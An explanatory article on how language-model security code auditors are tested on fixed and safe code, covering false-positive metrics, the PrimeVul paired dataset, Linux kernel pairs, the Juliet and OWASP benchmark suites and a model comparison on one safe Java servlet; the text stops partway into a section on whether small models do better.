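# Testing language-model code auditors on fixed and safe code

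## What a false alarm is and why a detection score can hide it

An LLM code auditor is a large language model that reads a program's source code and reports security flaws in it, either alone or as part of a larger system. To test an auditor, researchers usually start with code whose flaws they already know and count how many the auditor reports. An auditor that reports a flaw in every piece of code gets a perfect count. Some researchers therefore also test the auditor on either the repaired version of the same code or code that never had a flaw. A reported flaw that does not exist is a false alarm, or false positive.

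### Flaws, patches and their catalogue numbers

A vulnerability is a flaw that an attacker can use to make code do something it should not. The formal definition in the CVE Program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2026) requires that confidentiality, integrity or availability is harmed (an attacker reads secret data, alters data or stops the system from working) or that a security policy is breached. A bug that only draws a menu in the wrong colour is not a vulnerability under this definition.

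Suppose a C program takes the name a visitor enters and copies it to a 64-byte block of memory. The program doesn't check the name's length, so a longer name overwrites whatever is stored next to the block. An attacker who chooses the extra bytes well may be able to crash the program or take it over. The fix is to add one line, just before the copy, that rejects any name too long to fit. Programmers call a fix like this a patch, and the recorded change to the project's code a commit.

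Real patches often contain more than a security fix. According to the US standards institute NIST's glossary entry *patch management* (2016), patches correct functionality problems as well as security problems. Ding, Fu and colleagues (2024) found in *Vulnerability Detection with Code Language Models* that a commit that fixes a vulnerability often also changes harmless code around it.

Once the flaw is public, it can get a CVE (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures) record, a numbered catalogue entry that lets people in different organisations be sure they are discussing the same flaw. A CWE (Common Weakness Enumeration) number identifies a type of mistake. *New to CWE*, an introduction by MITRE, which maintains the list, gives the example of CWE-798, the number for passwords or cryptographic keys that a developer has written directly into the product. The overflowing name would fall under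 CWE-787, which OpenSSF's *Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE)* lists as "Out-of-bounds Write". Many CVEs can share one CWE, so an auditor can name the right CWE and still point at the wrong line.

An auditor's simplest output is a yes or no about one function, a named block of code that does one job. A fuller answer is a list of findings, each with a place in the code, a type of flaw and an explanation of how an attack would work. In *Beyond True or False*, Lu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) asked for something in between, a verdict plus a stated root cause. They used two prompts. One gave the model only the code and its context. The other also named a CWE and asked whether a flaw of that type was present. A tester can compare a stated cause with the code, whereas a bare "yes" leaves only the label to check.

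### The standard scores

Suppose a tester gives an auditor 100 vulnerable functions and 100 safe ones and gets these counts.

| | Flagged | Cleared | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vulnerable functions | 80 (flaws found) | 20 (flaws missed) | 100 |
| Safe functions | 30 (false alarms) | 70 (correctly cleared) | 100 |

The detection rate, which many papers call recall or sensitivity, is the share of vulnerable functions that the auditor flags, here 80 of 100, or 80%. The false-positive rate is the share of safe functions that it flags, 30 of 100, or 30%. Specificity is one minus the false-positive rate, or 70%. Precision is the share of the auditor's reports that are correct, 80 of 110, or 73%. Accuracy is the share of all functions that the auditor classifies correctly, 150 of 200, or 75%.

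F1 combines precision (P) and detection rate (R) into one number, their harmonic mean:

F1 = 2 × P × R / (P + R)

In counts, the F1 score is (2 × flaws found) / (2 × flaws found + false alarms + missed flaws). For the table, that is 160/210, or 0.76. The formula does not use the 70 correctly cleared functions.

An auditor that flags everything has a detection rate of 100%, a false-positive rate of 100%, a precision of 50%, and an F1 of 200/300, or 0.67. That F1 looks like a respectable, middling score, and very different auditors get the same one. An auditor that finds 60 of the 100 flaws and raises 20 false alarms also has an F1 of 0.67. So does an auditor that finds 50 flaws and raises no false alarms, which a development team could use immediately.

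On a balanced test, an auditor that cannot tell vulnerable functions from safe ones can raise its F1 just by flagging more functions. If it flags a random share q of all functions, its precision stays at about 50% and its detection rate is about q, so its F1 is about q / (q + 0.5). Flagging half of the functions gives 0.50, flagging nine in ten gives 0.64, and flagging all of them gives 0.67.

### What happens when flaws are rare

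Half of the functions in the table were vulnerable. In real projects only a tiny share are, which changes what the scores mean for the person reading the reports.

An auditor with a detection rate of 90% and a false-positive rate of 10% would have a precision of 90% and an F1 of 0.90 on a balanced test. In a project with 10,000 functions, 10 of them vulnerable, the same auditor would find 9 of the 10 flaws. It would also flag 10% of the 9,990 safe functions, which is 999 false alarms. The reviewer would get 1,008 reports, or 112 for each real flaw found. At ten minutes a report, that is nearly 19 hours of reading per flaw.

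Raising the detection rate barely helps. If the auditor found all 10 flaws, the reviewer would still read 101 reports for each one found. If the auditor still finds 9 of the 10, cutting the false-positive rate to 5% lowers that figure to about 57, and cutting it to 0.5%, the ceiling Ding and colleagues use in one of their scores, lowers it to between six and seven.

Accuracy doesn't show whether an auditor is useful here. The auditor in the example judges 9,000 of 10,000 functions correctly, so its accuracy is 90%, but a program that clears every function without reading it would reach 99.9%. Ding and colleagues reject accuracy for this reason. They also reject F1 because it gives missed flaws and false alarms the same weight, although in practice the main difficulty is keeping false alarms down. Their objection to F1 is fair, but much of the problem comes from computing it on a balanced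 sample. On the project's real mix of code, the same auditor's F1 falls from 0.90 to 0.018, which is clearly a poor score.

Precision and F1 thus depend on how many vulnerable functions the tester included. The detection rate and the false-positive rate do not, so they are better for estimating how an auditor will perform on a project. But even these rates apply to the project only if its safe code resembles the safe code in the test. A recently repaired function still looks much like a vulnerable one, unlike most functions in a project.

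### Three ways for a report to be wrong

Some false alarms are hallucinations, but not all. For code auditing, it makes sense to define a hallucination as a confident statement that the code in front of the model contradicts or does not support. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) uses the word for plausible falsehoods, and separates those that contradict the user's prompt from those that contradict the training data or the outside world. In one example of the first kind, DeepSeek-V3 was asked how many Ds are in DEEPSEEK and answered "2" or "3" in ten separate trials, even though the word was in the prompt. An auditor is in much the same position, since the code it describes is in its prompt. The review *Fostering effective hybrid human-LLM reasoning and decision making* also counts statements that the given material can neither confirm nor refute.

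Go back to the C program, now with its length check in place, and suppose the auditor flags it anyway.

A model might invent a fact, such as reporting that the program releases the same block of memory twice when the code never releases any memory. Lu and colleagues include invented facts in their list of reasoning failures, and give made-up variable names and function calls as the typical cases. Anyone can refute such a report by searching the code.

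The auditor might instead cite only real lines and describe the 64-byte block and the copy correctly, but wrongly conclude that a long name will overflow the block, because it overlooked the new check or misjudged what the program does when a name fails it. Lu and colleagues file such errors under several other headings, including misread data flow, misread control flow and arguments that leave out an existing safeguard. This report is harder to refute because someone has to follow the program step by step.

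The auditor might also remark that the function rejects a long name silently, so the calling code could continue with the previous visitor's name. The answer key lists this function as fixed, so a tester who follows it will record a false alarm. But whether the remark is wrong depends on the calling code, which the auditor may never have seen. Kalai and colleagues leave cases like this outside their definition of an error, because nobody can judge them from the prompt and the response alone. The CVE Program's official rules tell the organisations that assign CVE numbers to use their judgement about what counts as a vulnerability, and warn that decisions about insecure default settings are more open to dispute than others.

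The code contradicts both the invented fact and the wrong inference, so both are hallucinations under the broad definition, though Lu and colleagues use the word only for invented facts. A defensible worry is not a hallucination as long as the auditor presents it as a worry. If the auditor states flatly that the caller reuses the old name, without having seen the caller, it claims more than the code supports.

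A yes-or-no test counts all three reports as false positives, so the false-positive rate does not measure how often the auditor hallucinates. A tester who wants to know which kind of error an auditor makes has to read its reasons. This applies to correct verdicts too, because an auditor can flag a vulnerable function for a flaw that isn't there.

### Why the repaired version makes a good test

If an auditor flags a function that nobody has studied before, proving it wrong means showing that no attack on the function can succeed, which is very hard unless the code is small. The question is much narrower for repaired code, where the developers identified a specific flaw and changed specific lines to remove it. If the auditor claims that this flaw is still there, a reviewer can refute the claim by checking it against the patch. In the C program, the reviewer can point to the length check.

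The comparison is also controlled, because the two versions share their project, variable names, style and nearly all of their lines. An auditor that flags code merely because it contains a memory copy will flag both. Ding and colleagues used such pairs to test whether models could tell a vulnerable function from its fixed counterpart. If a pair counts as correct only when the auditor flags the vulnerable version and clears the fixed one, an auditor that flags everything scores zero instead of 0.67.

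There is a more general argument behind this, about how people grade language models. Kalai and colleagues, who worked at OpenAI and Georgia Tech, compare the usual benchmark to an exam in which a right answer earns one point and a wrong answer or a blank earns nothing. A guess has some chance of earning the point and a blank has none. It follows that a model which wants the highest expected score should never answer "I don't know", however unsure it is. Their remedy is an old one from school exams, a deduction for wrong answers, with the size of the deduction stated in the question. For a chosen confidence threshold t, a wrong answer costs t / (1 − t) points. A model that is right with probability p can then expect

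p − (1 − p) × t / (1 − t)

points from answering, against zero for a blank. The expression is above zero exactly when p is greater than t. At a threshold of 75% a wrong answer costs three points, and a guess at even odds loses a point on average.

On a test that contains only vulnerable code, "vulnerable" is always the correct answer and "no flaw found" never is. Adding fixed or safe code lets the test penalize false alarms. If finding a real flaw has value v to the reviewer and a false alarm does harm c, a flag is worth raising when the chance that it is right exceeds c / (c + v). Accuracy on a balanced test gives the two equal weight, which sets the threshold at 50%. In the project with 10,000 functions, fewer than 1% of the flags were right, so reading them all is worthwhile only if the value of finding one real flaw is at least 111 times the harm of a false alarm, which may well be true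 for some software.

A detection-only test cannot separate a good auditor from one that always says yes, so a developer who picked models by such a score would have no reason to avoid the second. This does not show that any given auditor raises false alarms because it was trained on such tests. The best evidence that scoring can push developers the wrong way comes from trivia questions. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026) gave four leading models 4,326 short factual questions and tried a simple safeguard, in which the model answers twice and abstains if its two answers disagree. With OpenAI's GPT-5, the safeguard cut accuracy from 0.49 to 0.42, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would have rejected it. But when each wrong answer lost one point, the same safeguard raised the score from 0.05 to 0.28.

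The researchers then wrote the scoring rule into each question, and the models abstained more as the penalty for a wrong answer rose, but not enough. When the penalty was three or nine points, all four models scored below zero without the safeguard, so each would have done better by declining every question.

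## PrimeVul: every vulnerable function paired with its fix

In early work on vulnerability detection, researchers usually fine-tuned smaller language models rather than using large chat models. This meant taking a model already trained on a lot of code and training it further on functions labelled vulnerable or safe. The resulting model gave each new function a probability of being vulnerable.

Risse and Böhme (2023), in *Uncovering the Limits of Machine Learning for Automatic Vulnerability Detection*, tested six such models on pairs of vulnerable and fixed functions. They started from Devign, a dataset of C functions from the open-source video library FFmpeg and the open-source emulator QEMU. Devign holds each function as it stood before a commit, so it has no fixed versions. Risse and Böhme used the commit numbers to fetch the fixed versions, creating a dataset of about 13,100 pairs called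 VulnPatchPairs.

On Devign's ordinary test set, the six models classified an average of 66% of functions correctly. On the pairs, they averaged 43%, below the 50% expected from guessing. Their average false-positive rate rose from 13% to 65%, but this result is less reliable than the fall in accuracy because the figures behind it are inconsistent. For example, the published table lists a detection rate of 100% and a false-positive rate of 82% for a model called CoTexT. On a test with equal numbers of vulnerable and fixed functions, those rates would give an accuracy of 59%, but the table lists 50%. The figures may come from different points in training.

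Another experiment in the same paper suggests why the models failed. When Risse and Böhme pasted a piece of training code into each test function as a comment, accuracy fell by 2 to 12 points, depending on the model. A comment doesn't change what a program does, so the models were relying partly on text that has nothing to do with security.

### Building PrimeVul

Ding and colleagues wanted pairs from many more projects, with better labels. They pooled the security-related commits from four earlier datasets (BigVul, CrossVul, CVEFixes and DiverseVul) and left out Devign because many of its commits were unrelated to security.

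Ding and colleagues then removed duplicate functions. In CVEFixes, 18.9% of the vulnerable functions in the test portion also appear in the training portion, and in BigVul 12.7% do, so a model can score by remembering the answer. DiverseVul had already been de-duplicated, but 3.3% were left because copies with different spacing had counted as different functions. The researchers therefore stripped spaces, tabs and line breaks from every function before computing its hash, a short fingerprint that is the same for identical texts. They dropped a function if its hash was the same before and after a commit, because only its layout had changed. If two functions shared a hash, they kept one.

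The older datasets had labelled every function that a security commit touched as vulnerable. PrimeVul uses two stricter rules:

- **OneFunc:** a function counts as vulnerable if it is the only function that the commit changed.
- **NVDCheck:** a function counts as vulnerable if the flaw's description in the National Vulnerability Database names it. It also counts if the description names its file and the commit changed no other function in that file.

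Suppose the commit that adds the length check to the C program also adjusts two functions that call the repaired one. OneFunc would label none of the three as vulnerable. NVDCheck would label the repaired function if the public description names it. PrimeVul leaves out any commit in which neither rule labels a function. The fixed versions of the labelled functions count as safe, and so do the functions the commit didn't change.

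This produced 6,968 vulnerable and 228,800 safe functions from 755 projects. Ding and colleagues sorted them by commit date and used the oldest 80% for training, the next 10% for adjusting the models and the newest 10% for the test. They kept functions from the same commit together, so a model cannot be trained on a fix and then tested on the older, flawed version. But splitting by date only prevents leaks from PrimeVul's own training portion. A model like GPT-4 may have been trained on public copies of some test functions long before the test.

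PrimeVul matched each vulnerable function with its fixed version and kept the pair if the two shared at least 80% of their text. Some functions had no match because the patch had deleted them. That left 5,480 pairs, 564 of them in the test set. The 80% rule deliberately makes the test hard, but it also means the pair results provide little evidence about flaws that took a large rewrite to fix.

Later studies, including one of Claude Opus 4.6, use 435 test pairs instead of 564, probably because of a second release. In September 2024, the team announced version 0.1 in the project's code repository, DLVulDet's *PrimeVul* (2024). This version adds commit messages, CVE descriptions and whole source files, and keeps only the vulnerabilities for which the team could retrieve them. The missing pairs are thus the ones with the poorest records rather than a random sample, so a percentage on 435 pairs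 is not strictly comparable with one on 564.

### How good the labels are

To check the two rules, Ding and colleagues sampled, for each rule, 50 functions it had labelled vulnerable. Three annotators, one of them a senior security expert, read the code, the commit message and the CVE description and decided by majority vote whether each function was vulnerable. They agreed with 86% of OneFunc's labels and 92% of NVDCheck's. With only 50 functions per rule, the true rates could plausibly be anywhere from 74% to 93% for OneFunc and from 81% to 97% for NVDCheck.

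Most earlier datasets had far less accurate labels. The same annotators found 24% of labels correct in Devign and 36% in VulnPatchPairs. For the four datasets that went into PrimeVul, Ding and colleagues quote an earlier audit by the DiverseVul team, which found that the share of correct labels ranged from 25% in BigVul to 60% in DiverseVul itself. The exception was SVEN, a hand-labelled dataset with 94% of labels correct but only 803 vulnerable functions.

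The percentages understate how much experts disagree about these judgements. Risse and Böhme had checked 100 functions that Devign labels vulnerable and found that 68 were. Ding and colleagues attributed their lower figures to a stricter standard, because they counted a function only if it was a security risk by itself. But only 18% of the functions in their Devign sample were part of a flaw spread over several functions. Adding those to the 24% they counted as vulnerable gives 42%, still well below 68%. The rest of the gap must come from sampling error or from disagreement about whether a commit concerned security.

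Label errors at PrimeVul's rate limit the pair score. If about one in ten functions labeled vulnerable is harmless, a perfect auditor will clear both functions in those pairs and get only about 90% of pairs right. Every model in the 2024 experiments scored far below that, so label errors can't explain their results.

The annotators checked only the vulnerable functions, though, so nobody confirmed that the fixed functions had no other flaws or that each patch had fully worked. This hardly matters for counting missed flaws, but it matters a lot for counting false alarms, because an auditor that finds a second, real flaw in a fixed function is marked wrong. Ding and colleagues also concede that even a person may be unable to judge some functions without seeing the surrounding code.

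### Four outcomes for a pair

An auditor that gives a yes-or-no answer on each half of a pair can produce four results.

| | Fixed side cleared | Fixed side flagged |
|---|---|---|
| **Vulnerable side flagged** | pair-correct (P-C) | both-flagged (P-V) |
| **Vulnerable side cleared** | both-cleared (P-B) | reversed (P-R) |

The usual rates follow from these four shares. The detection rate is P-C + P-V, and the false-positive rate on fixed code is P-V + P-R. Subtracting one from the other cancels P-V and leaves

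detection rate − false-positive rate = P-C − P-R.

This difference is the net score. Ding and colleagues don't report it, but readers can calculate it from their tables. It is zero for an auditor whose answers don't depend on whether it is reading the vulnerable function or its fix, however often it says "vulnerable".

Accuracy on pairs is 50% plus half the net score, so the 43% on VulnPatchPairs means that reversed pairs outnumbered correct ones by about 13 in every 100. Models that could not detect the patches would have scored 50%. These models did react to something in the patches, but more often in the wrong direction than the right one.

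Ding and colleagues also introduced the Vulnerability Detection Score, which they compute on the full test set. A fine-tuned model outputs the probability that a function is vulnerable, and the tester decides how high it must be to count as an alarm. Ding and colleagues set this threshold so that the model flags at most 0.5% of the safe functions, or 126 of the 25,216 in the test set. The score is the share of vulnerable functions the model misses at that threshold, so lower is better. A model that flags functions at random would score 99.5%.

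Unlike the pair score, this score measures how many flaws a team would find if it could tolerate only a few false alarms. But nearly all the safe functions in the full test set are unrelated to any of the flaws, so a model can score fairly well without being able to recognise a repair. The score can also be computed only for models that output a probability. Ding and colleagues did not report it for the GPT models, which they ran only on the pairs to save money.

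### The results in 2024

StarCoder2, an open model with 7 billion parameters, was fine-tuned on BigVul and scored an F1 of 68.26 on BigVul's own test functions. On PrimeVul, its F1 was 3.09. Its accuracy there was 97.09%, slightly below the 97.3% it would have scored by labeling every function as not vulnerable. It missed 96.83% of the vulnerable functions at the permitted false-positive rate, and it labeled both functions correctly in only 0.89% of pairs.

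The table below gives the pair results in percent. The last three columns follow from the other four.

| Model and setting | P-C | P-V | P-B | P-R | Detection rate | False-positive rate | Net score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| StarCoder2, trained and tested on BigVul | 35.2 | 42.0 | 20.6 | 2.2 | 77.2 | 44.2 | 33.1 |
| StarCoder2, trained on BigVul, tested on PrimeVul | 0.9 | 0.9 | 97.7 | 0.5 | 1.8 | 1.4 | 0.4 |
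| StarCoder2, trained and tested on PrimeVul | 2.3 | 8.2 | 88.3 | 1.2 | 10.5 | 9.4 | 1.1 |
| GPT-3.5, two examples in the prompt | 5.7 | 13.8 | 77.8 | 2.7 | 19.5 | 16.5 | 3.0 |
| GPT-3.5, step-by-step reasoning | 6.2 | 4.8 | 83.5 | 5.5 | 11.0 | 10.3 | 0.7 |
| GPT-4, two examples in the prompt | 5.1 | 71.6 | 21.5 | 1.8 | 76.8 | 73.4 | 3.4 |
| GPT-4, step-by-step reasoning | 12.9 | 54.3 | 24.5 | 8.3 | 67.2 | 62.6 | 4.6 |
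| Coin flip | 22.7 | 26.2 | 26.4 | 24.7 | 48.9 | 50.9 | −2.0 |

The fine-tuned models failed on PrimeVul mostly by labeling both functions in a pair safe. All five open models that Ding and colleagues trained on it did this for 84% to 88% of pairs, and flagged both functions in only 8% to 13%. The fine-tuned models would look excellent if judged by false alarms alone, since the StarCoder2 trained on BigVul flagged just 1.4% of fixed functions. PrimeVul's main finding about fine-tuned models is therefore that they missed most vulnerable functions, and it is only weak evidence that they flag code indiscriminately.

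One possible cause was the training data, which has 32 safe functions for each vulnerable one, so "safe" is nearly always the right guess. Ding and colleagues trained another of the models, UniXcoder, with missed flaws penalised up to 40 times as heavily. The model then flagged functions as vulnerable more often, and the both-flagged share rose from 12% to between 18% and 26%. The Vulnerability Detection Score stayed near 90%, so the model was about as bad as before at finding flaws within the false-alarm limit.

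GPT-4 failed in the opposite way. When given two worked examples and asked for a yes-or-no answer, it flagged 73% of the fixed functions. Letting it reason step by step reduced that to 63%, but the share of vulnerable functions it flagged also fell by nearly 10 points, so the net score rose only from 3.4 to 4.6.

GPT-4 could tell vulnerable functions from their fixes, but just barely and far too rarely to be useful. With reasoning, it got about 73 pairs right and reversed 47, a wider gap than luck would usually produce, whereas a coin flip reverses about as many pairs as it gets right. Ding and colleagues were therefore too harsh in concluding that GPT-4 was no better than random guessing because it got 12.9% of pairs right and a coin flip gets 22.7%. A coin flip's score is also the right chance level only for a model that flags half of the code it sees. *A Function-Level Vulnerability Score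 Measures Flag Rate More Than the Model* (2026) covers how flag rate affects paired scores.

### Training on unrelated safe code

Huang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Do Fine-Tuned LLMs Understand Vulnerabilities?*, tested whether fine-tuned models learn to recognize the kinds of function that tend to be vulnerable rather than the flaws themselves. They call this the Semantic Trap. Such a model would do well when the safe examples are functions with other purposes, but badly when they are fixed versions of the vulnerable functions.

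They pooled PrimeVul, DiverseVul and CVEFixes and built two datasets that share 24,747 vulnerable functions. One adds 19,418 fixed versions of those functions, and the other 19,418 unrelated safe functions. They fine-tuned five open models with roughly 7 to 8 billion parameters on each dataset and tested every model on both.

The models that trained on unrelated safe code, and gave only a verdict, produced these results:

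| Safe side of the test | Detection rate | False-positive rate | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unrelated safe functions | 80–85% | 22–30% | 78–84 |
| Fixed versions | 97–98% | 94–95% | 72–73 |

The gap between the detection rate and the false-positive rate fell from at least 49 points to about 3. F1 reflects little of this drop. It fell by only 6 to 11 points, and an auditor that flagged every function would also score about 72 on the second test.

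Qwen3-8B's detection rate rose from 84% to 97% between the tests, even though the two datasets contain the same vulnerable functions. The two test portions therefore probably contain different vulnerable functions. If Huang and colleagues split the two datasets separately, roughly nine in ten of the vulnerable functions in the second test had already appeared in the training data, labelled vulnerable, and their fixed versions were nearly identical to them. Part of the collapse would then come from remembering particular functions, which is a less general failure than the one the researchers describe.

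Training on the pairs reduces the problem only slightly. The researchers trained and tested models on the pairs alone, keeping all the functions of a commit on the same side of the split. These models still flagged 46% to 68% of the fixed functions, compared with 57% to 78% of the vulnerable ones, a gap of 5 to 11 points.

Patch size may matter too. In another experiment on complete pairs, Qwen3-8B had a gap of 8 points when the two versions were nearly identical and 28 points in the group with the largest patches. Larger patches are also easier for people, and the correlation with patch size across individual functions was very weak (−0.07). The result still suggests that PrimeVul's 80% rule selects for the pairs on which models do worst.

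Huang and colleagues also trained a second version of each model to explain itself before giving a verdict. A stronger model (GPT-5.4 is the example given) wrote the training explanations with access to the correct label and the developer's commit message. For Llama-3.1-8B trained on unrelated code, this cut the share of fixed functions flagged from 94% to 65%. But its detection rate also fell, from 97% to 69%, so the gap between the two rates only widened from 2.6 to 4.8 points. As with GPT-4, most of the drop in false alarms came from flagging fewer functions overall, both vulnerable and fixed.

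The written explanations give some idea of how many false alarms involve hallucination. The language model Qwen3.5-plus sorted the faulty explanations into eight kinds of error. When Qwen2.5-Coder was trained on unrelated code and tested on fixed versions, 32% of its false alarms came from misreading the order in which the code runs, and 18% from mistakes about what library functions do. Among its missed flaws, the same two errors made up 6% and 5%. Both would usually count as hallucinations in the broad sense. But Qwen3.5-plus compared each explanation with a reference written by a model that had been given the label, so it had to classify even a defensible concern about fixed code as an error.

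### Cleaner pairs from the Linux kernel

If PrimeVul's labels or its isolated functions were the main obstacle, models should do better on hand-cleaned pairs. Zibaeirad and Vieira (2026) built 417 such pairs from Linux kernel CVEs for *Calibration Without Comprehension*. Two reviewers removed changes unrelated to security. Where a flaw depended on several functions or on a type definition elsewhere, they kept those pieces together in one sample. The set includes 103 pairs from 2025, later than most of the tested models' training data.

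The researchers tested eight models as released and 15 fine-tuned versions. They summarised each model's tendency to flag or clear code with the Directional Failure Index, which is the share of vulnerable samples the model flags minus the share of fixed samples it clears. A large positive value means the model flags nearly everything, and a large negative value means it clears nearly everything.

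On the pairs from before 2025, with no hint about the type of flaw, the 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek-R1 flagged 96% of the vulnerable samples and cleared under 5% of the fixed ones. GPT-4.1-mini flagged 6% and cleared 94%. Despite these opposite tendencies, their accuracies over all the tests were similar, at 49.9% and 50.6%. The best of the 23 models, CodeLlama, reached 52.1%, equivalent to a net score of about 4, which is close to GPT-4's score on PrimeVul two years earlier.

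Rewording the prompt could switch a model from mostly flagging code to mostly clearing it. Mistral flagged 88% of the vulnerable samples and cleared 10.5% of the fixed ones when asked an open question. When the prompt named a CWE to check for, it flagged 20% and cleared 74%. Its average accuracy on these pairs was below 50% with both prompts.

Zibaeirad and Vieira used PrimeVul as one of five fine-tuning datasets. They repeated the vulnerable examples 15 to 20 times during training to offset their rarity, but the three models trained on PrimeVul still flagged between 1% and 13% of the vulnerable samples from before 2025 and cleared 81% to 98% of the fixed ones. Ding and colleagues had also seen models label both the vulnerable function and its fix as safe.

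Zibaeirad and Vieira conclude that a model's original tendency to call code vulnerable or safe outweighs whatever fine-tuning adds. Their table only partly supports this. Llama 3.1 flagged 90% of the vulnerable samples after fine-tuning on the VDISC dataset but 0.3% after fine-tuning on the LineVul dataset, so training data can evidently move the same model from one extreme to the other. There is no fair before-and-after comparison for DeepSeek-R1, because the original version had 7 billion parameters and the fine-tuned one had 32 billion. Zibaeirad and Vieira are right, however, that a stronger tendency in either direction did not help the models distinguish flawed code from fixed code.

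Their test also covered only small or inexpensive models, which had to answer without worked examples, step-by-step instructions or tools, so it is poor evidence about the strongest models of late 2026.

The study also found that PrimeVul listed the CWE number the reviewers considered correct for only 61 of 88 samples that it shared with the kernel set. A tester who copies PrimeVul's CWE number into the prompt will therefore sometimes ask about the wrong kind of flaw.

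Zibaeirad and Vieira suggest contrastive training as one possible remedy, which teaches a model to represent vulnerable and fixed code differently. Ding and colleagues had tried a version that pushed apart any two samples with different labels, and UniXcoder's share of correct pairs rose from 1.6% to 2.3%. *PatchCon* (November 2026) applies the idea to each function and its own patch, and reports better results at telling the two apart in the Linux kernel. Functions from CVEs absent from the training data remained difficult for every model in that study. Its tests centred on vulnerable functions and their patches, so it is still unknown how many false alarms the method would raise on ordinary code.

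## A harmless Java servlet that looks like SQL injection

A fixed function may still contain a second flaw that nobody has noticed. This is much less likely in code that someone wrote specifically to be safe. Long before language models could audit code, engineers were using deliberately safe code to test conventional static-analysis tools, which search source code for flaws by applying set rules, without running the program.

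### Test suites with harmless look-alikes

The US National Security Agency first released its Juliet test suite in December 2010, according to NIST. In the suite's user guide, *Juliet Test Suite v1.2 for C/C++* (2012), the agency says it wrote artificial programs because reviewers often can't tell in a reasonable time whether a flaw that a tool reports in real software is correctly reported.

Version 1.2 has 61,387 test cases. Each contains a "bad" function with one deliberate flaw and, with few exceptions, one or more "good" functions that do a similar job safely. Some good functions pass harmless data to a risky operation, and others pass risky data to an operation that handles it properly. A tool that reports the target flaw in a good function has raised a false alarm. Testers usually ignore reports of other types of flaw, because the code contains many of them by accident.

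The function names contain the words "bad" and "good", which makes scoring easy. A language model can read those names too, so anyone who uses Juliet to test one should rename the functions first.

OWASP, a non-profit foundation for software security, released a similar suite for Java in 2015. Version 1.2 of the OWASP Benchmark, from June 2016, contains 2,740 servlets, which are small programs that answer requests from a web browser. Each has either one real flaw or one fake flaw. *Sifting the Noise* (Xiong and Zhang, 2026) reports that 1,415 are vulnerable and 1,325 are safe.

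OWASP scores a tool by subtracting its false-positive rate from its detection rate, the same subtraction that gives the net score on pairs. A tool that finds 98% of the real flaws and flags 5% of the fakes scores 93.

Xiong and Zhang ran four free tools on the suite. SonarQube flagged 95.6% of the vulnerable servlets and 94.6% of the safe ones, which would give it an OWASP score of 1, despite an F1 of 0.67. CodeQL flagged 97.0% and 68.2%, for a score of 29. These false-positive rates may be too high, because Xiong and Zhang appear to have counted a servlet as flagged if it had any alert, whatever the type of flaw. They counted 904 safe servlets flagged by CodeQL, whereas *ZeroFalse* (Iranmanesh, Moradi Sabet and colleagues, 2025) reports only 525 false alarms from it on the same suite.

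Almost half of the servlets in the OWASP Benchmark are safe, so it avoids one criticism of artificial test suites, that nearly every odd-looking snippet in them is a real flaw. Van Schaik made that criticism when announcing the OpenSSF CVE Benchmark, which runs conventional tools on 218 real JavaScript and TypeScript vulnerabilities and on their patched versions. The NSA warns of a more serious problem with its own artificial suite, Juliet. Each safe construct appears there only once, however common it is in real software, so a tool's false-positive rate on Juliet may be very different from its rate on a real project.

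### Following the list

AISLE, a security company that uses language models to find and repair flaws, asked models from several companies about one safe servlet from the OWASP Benchmark. Stanislav Fort, AISLE's founder and chief scientist, published the results in *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos* in April 2026.

The servlet looks up a user in a database by name and password. It builds the query in SQL, a database language, by pasting a piece of text between two quotation marks. If that text came straight from the visitor, an attacker could carry out an SQL injection by typing `' OR '1'='1`. The first quotation mark would end the password, and the rest would make the condition true for every user in the database.

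Before the servlet builds the query, however, it puts the visitor's input through a list.

| Code | What the list holds afterwards |
|---|---|
| `add("safe")` | "safe" |
| `add(param)` | "safe", the visitor's input |
| `add("moresafe")` | "safe", the visitor's input, "moresafe" |
| `remove(0)` | the visitor's input, "moresafe" |
| `get(1)` | no change; the servlet reads "moresafe" |

Java numbers list items from zero. The visitor's input starts as item 1, but removing item 0 shifts the input to item 0 and "moresafe" to item 1. The servlet therefore puts "moresafe" into the query no matter what the visitor typed. Anyone who forgets the shift will conclude that the visitor's input reaches the database. If the last step read item 0 instead, the input would reach the database and the servlet would be vulnerable.

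Conventional tools make the same mistake. Iranmanesh and colleagues show another servlet from the suite that uses the same list. CodeQL flags this servlet because the visitor's data enters the list and a value from the list reaches the query, but it doesn't determine which value.

### What the models answered

Fort lists 33 models in an appendix.

| Grade | Models |
|---|---|
| Correct in every run | Claude Opus 4.6, o3, GPT-OSS-20b, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Kimi K2, DeepSeek R1 |
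| Correct in some runs | Qwen3 32B (3 of 4), o4-mini (1 of 3) |
| Partial or borderline | Claude Opus 4, Opus 4.1, Opus 4.5 and Sonnet 4.6 |
| Unclear | GPT-5.4 Pro |
| Wrong in every run | Claude 3 Haiku, 3.5 Haiku, Haiku 4.5, Opus 3, 3.5 Sonnet, 3.7 Sonnet, Sonnet 4 and Sonnet 4.5; GPT-4o, GPT-4.5, GPT-4.1 (three sizes), GPT-5.4 Mini, GPT-5.4 Nano and GPT-OSS-120b; Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, Gemma 4 31B and Codestral |

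AISLE first ran the test in May 2025, so the newer models must have been added later. Claude Opus 4.6 passed, concluding that the code was "not exploitable today". In the main text, Fort counts every Anthropic model up to Opus 4.5 as a failure, which is harsher than the appendix.

Several models confidently gave a wrong trace. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote "Index 1: param → this is returned!", which would have been right before the removal. GPT-5.4 Nano described item 1 as "basically param", and Claude 3.7 Sonnet claimed that the code "actually retrieves user input". These errors are hallucinations in the broad sense, but they are wrong inferences about real code rather than invented facts.

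Some of the other failures were not tracing errors. Claude Sonnet 4 noticed "moresafe" but still rated the servlet a high risk. GPT-5.4 Pro worked out the right value in its reasoning but contradicted it in its answer.

The grades are also hard to reconcile with each other. Claude Sonnet 4.6 traced the list correctly but opened by warning of a "critical" flaw, and it got a borderline pass. GPT-OSS-120b also reasoned through the list and reported a critical flaw, but it failed.

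### Do small models do better?

Fort sees something close to "inverse scaling" in these results, meaning that small, cheap models outperform large, expensive ones. AISLE has a commercial interest in this reading because it sells a system that can run on many models and argues that the system matters more than the model.

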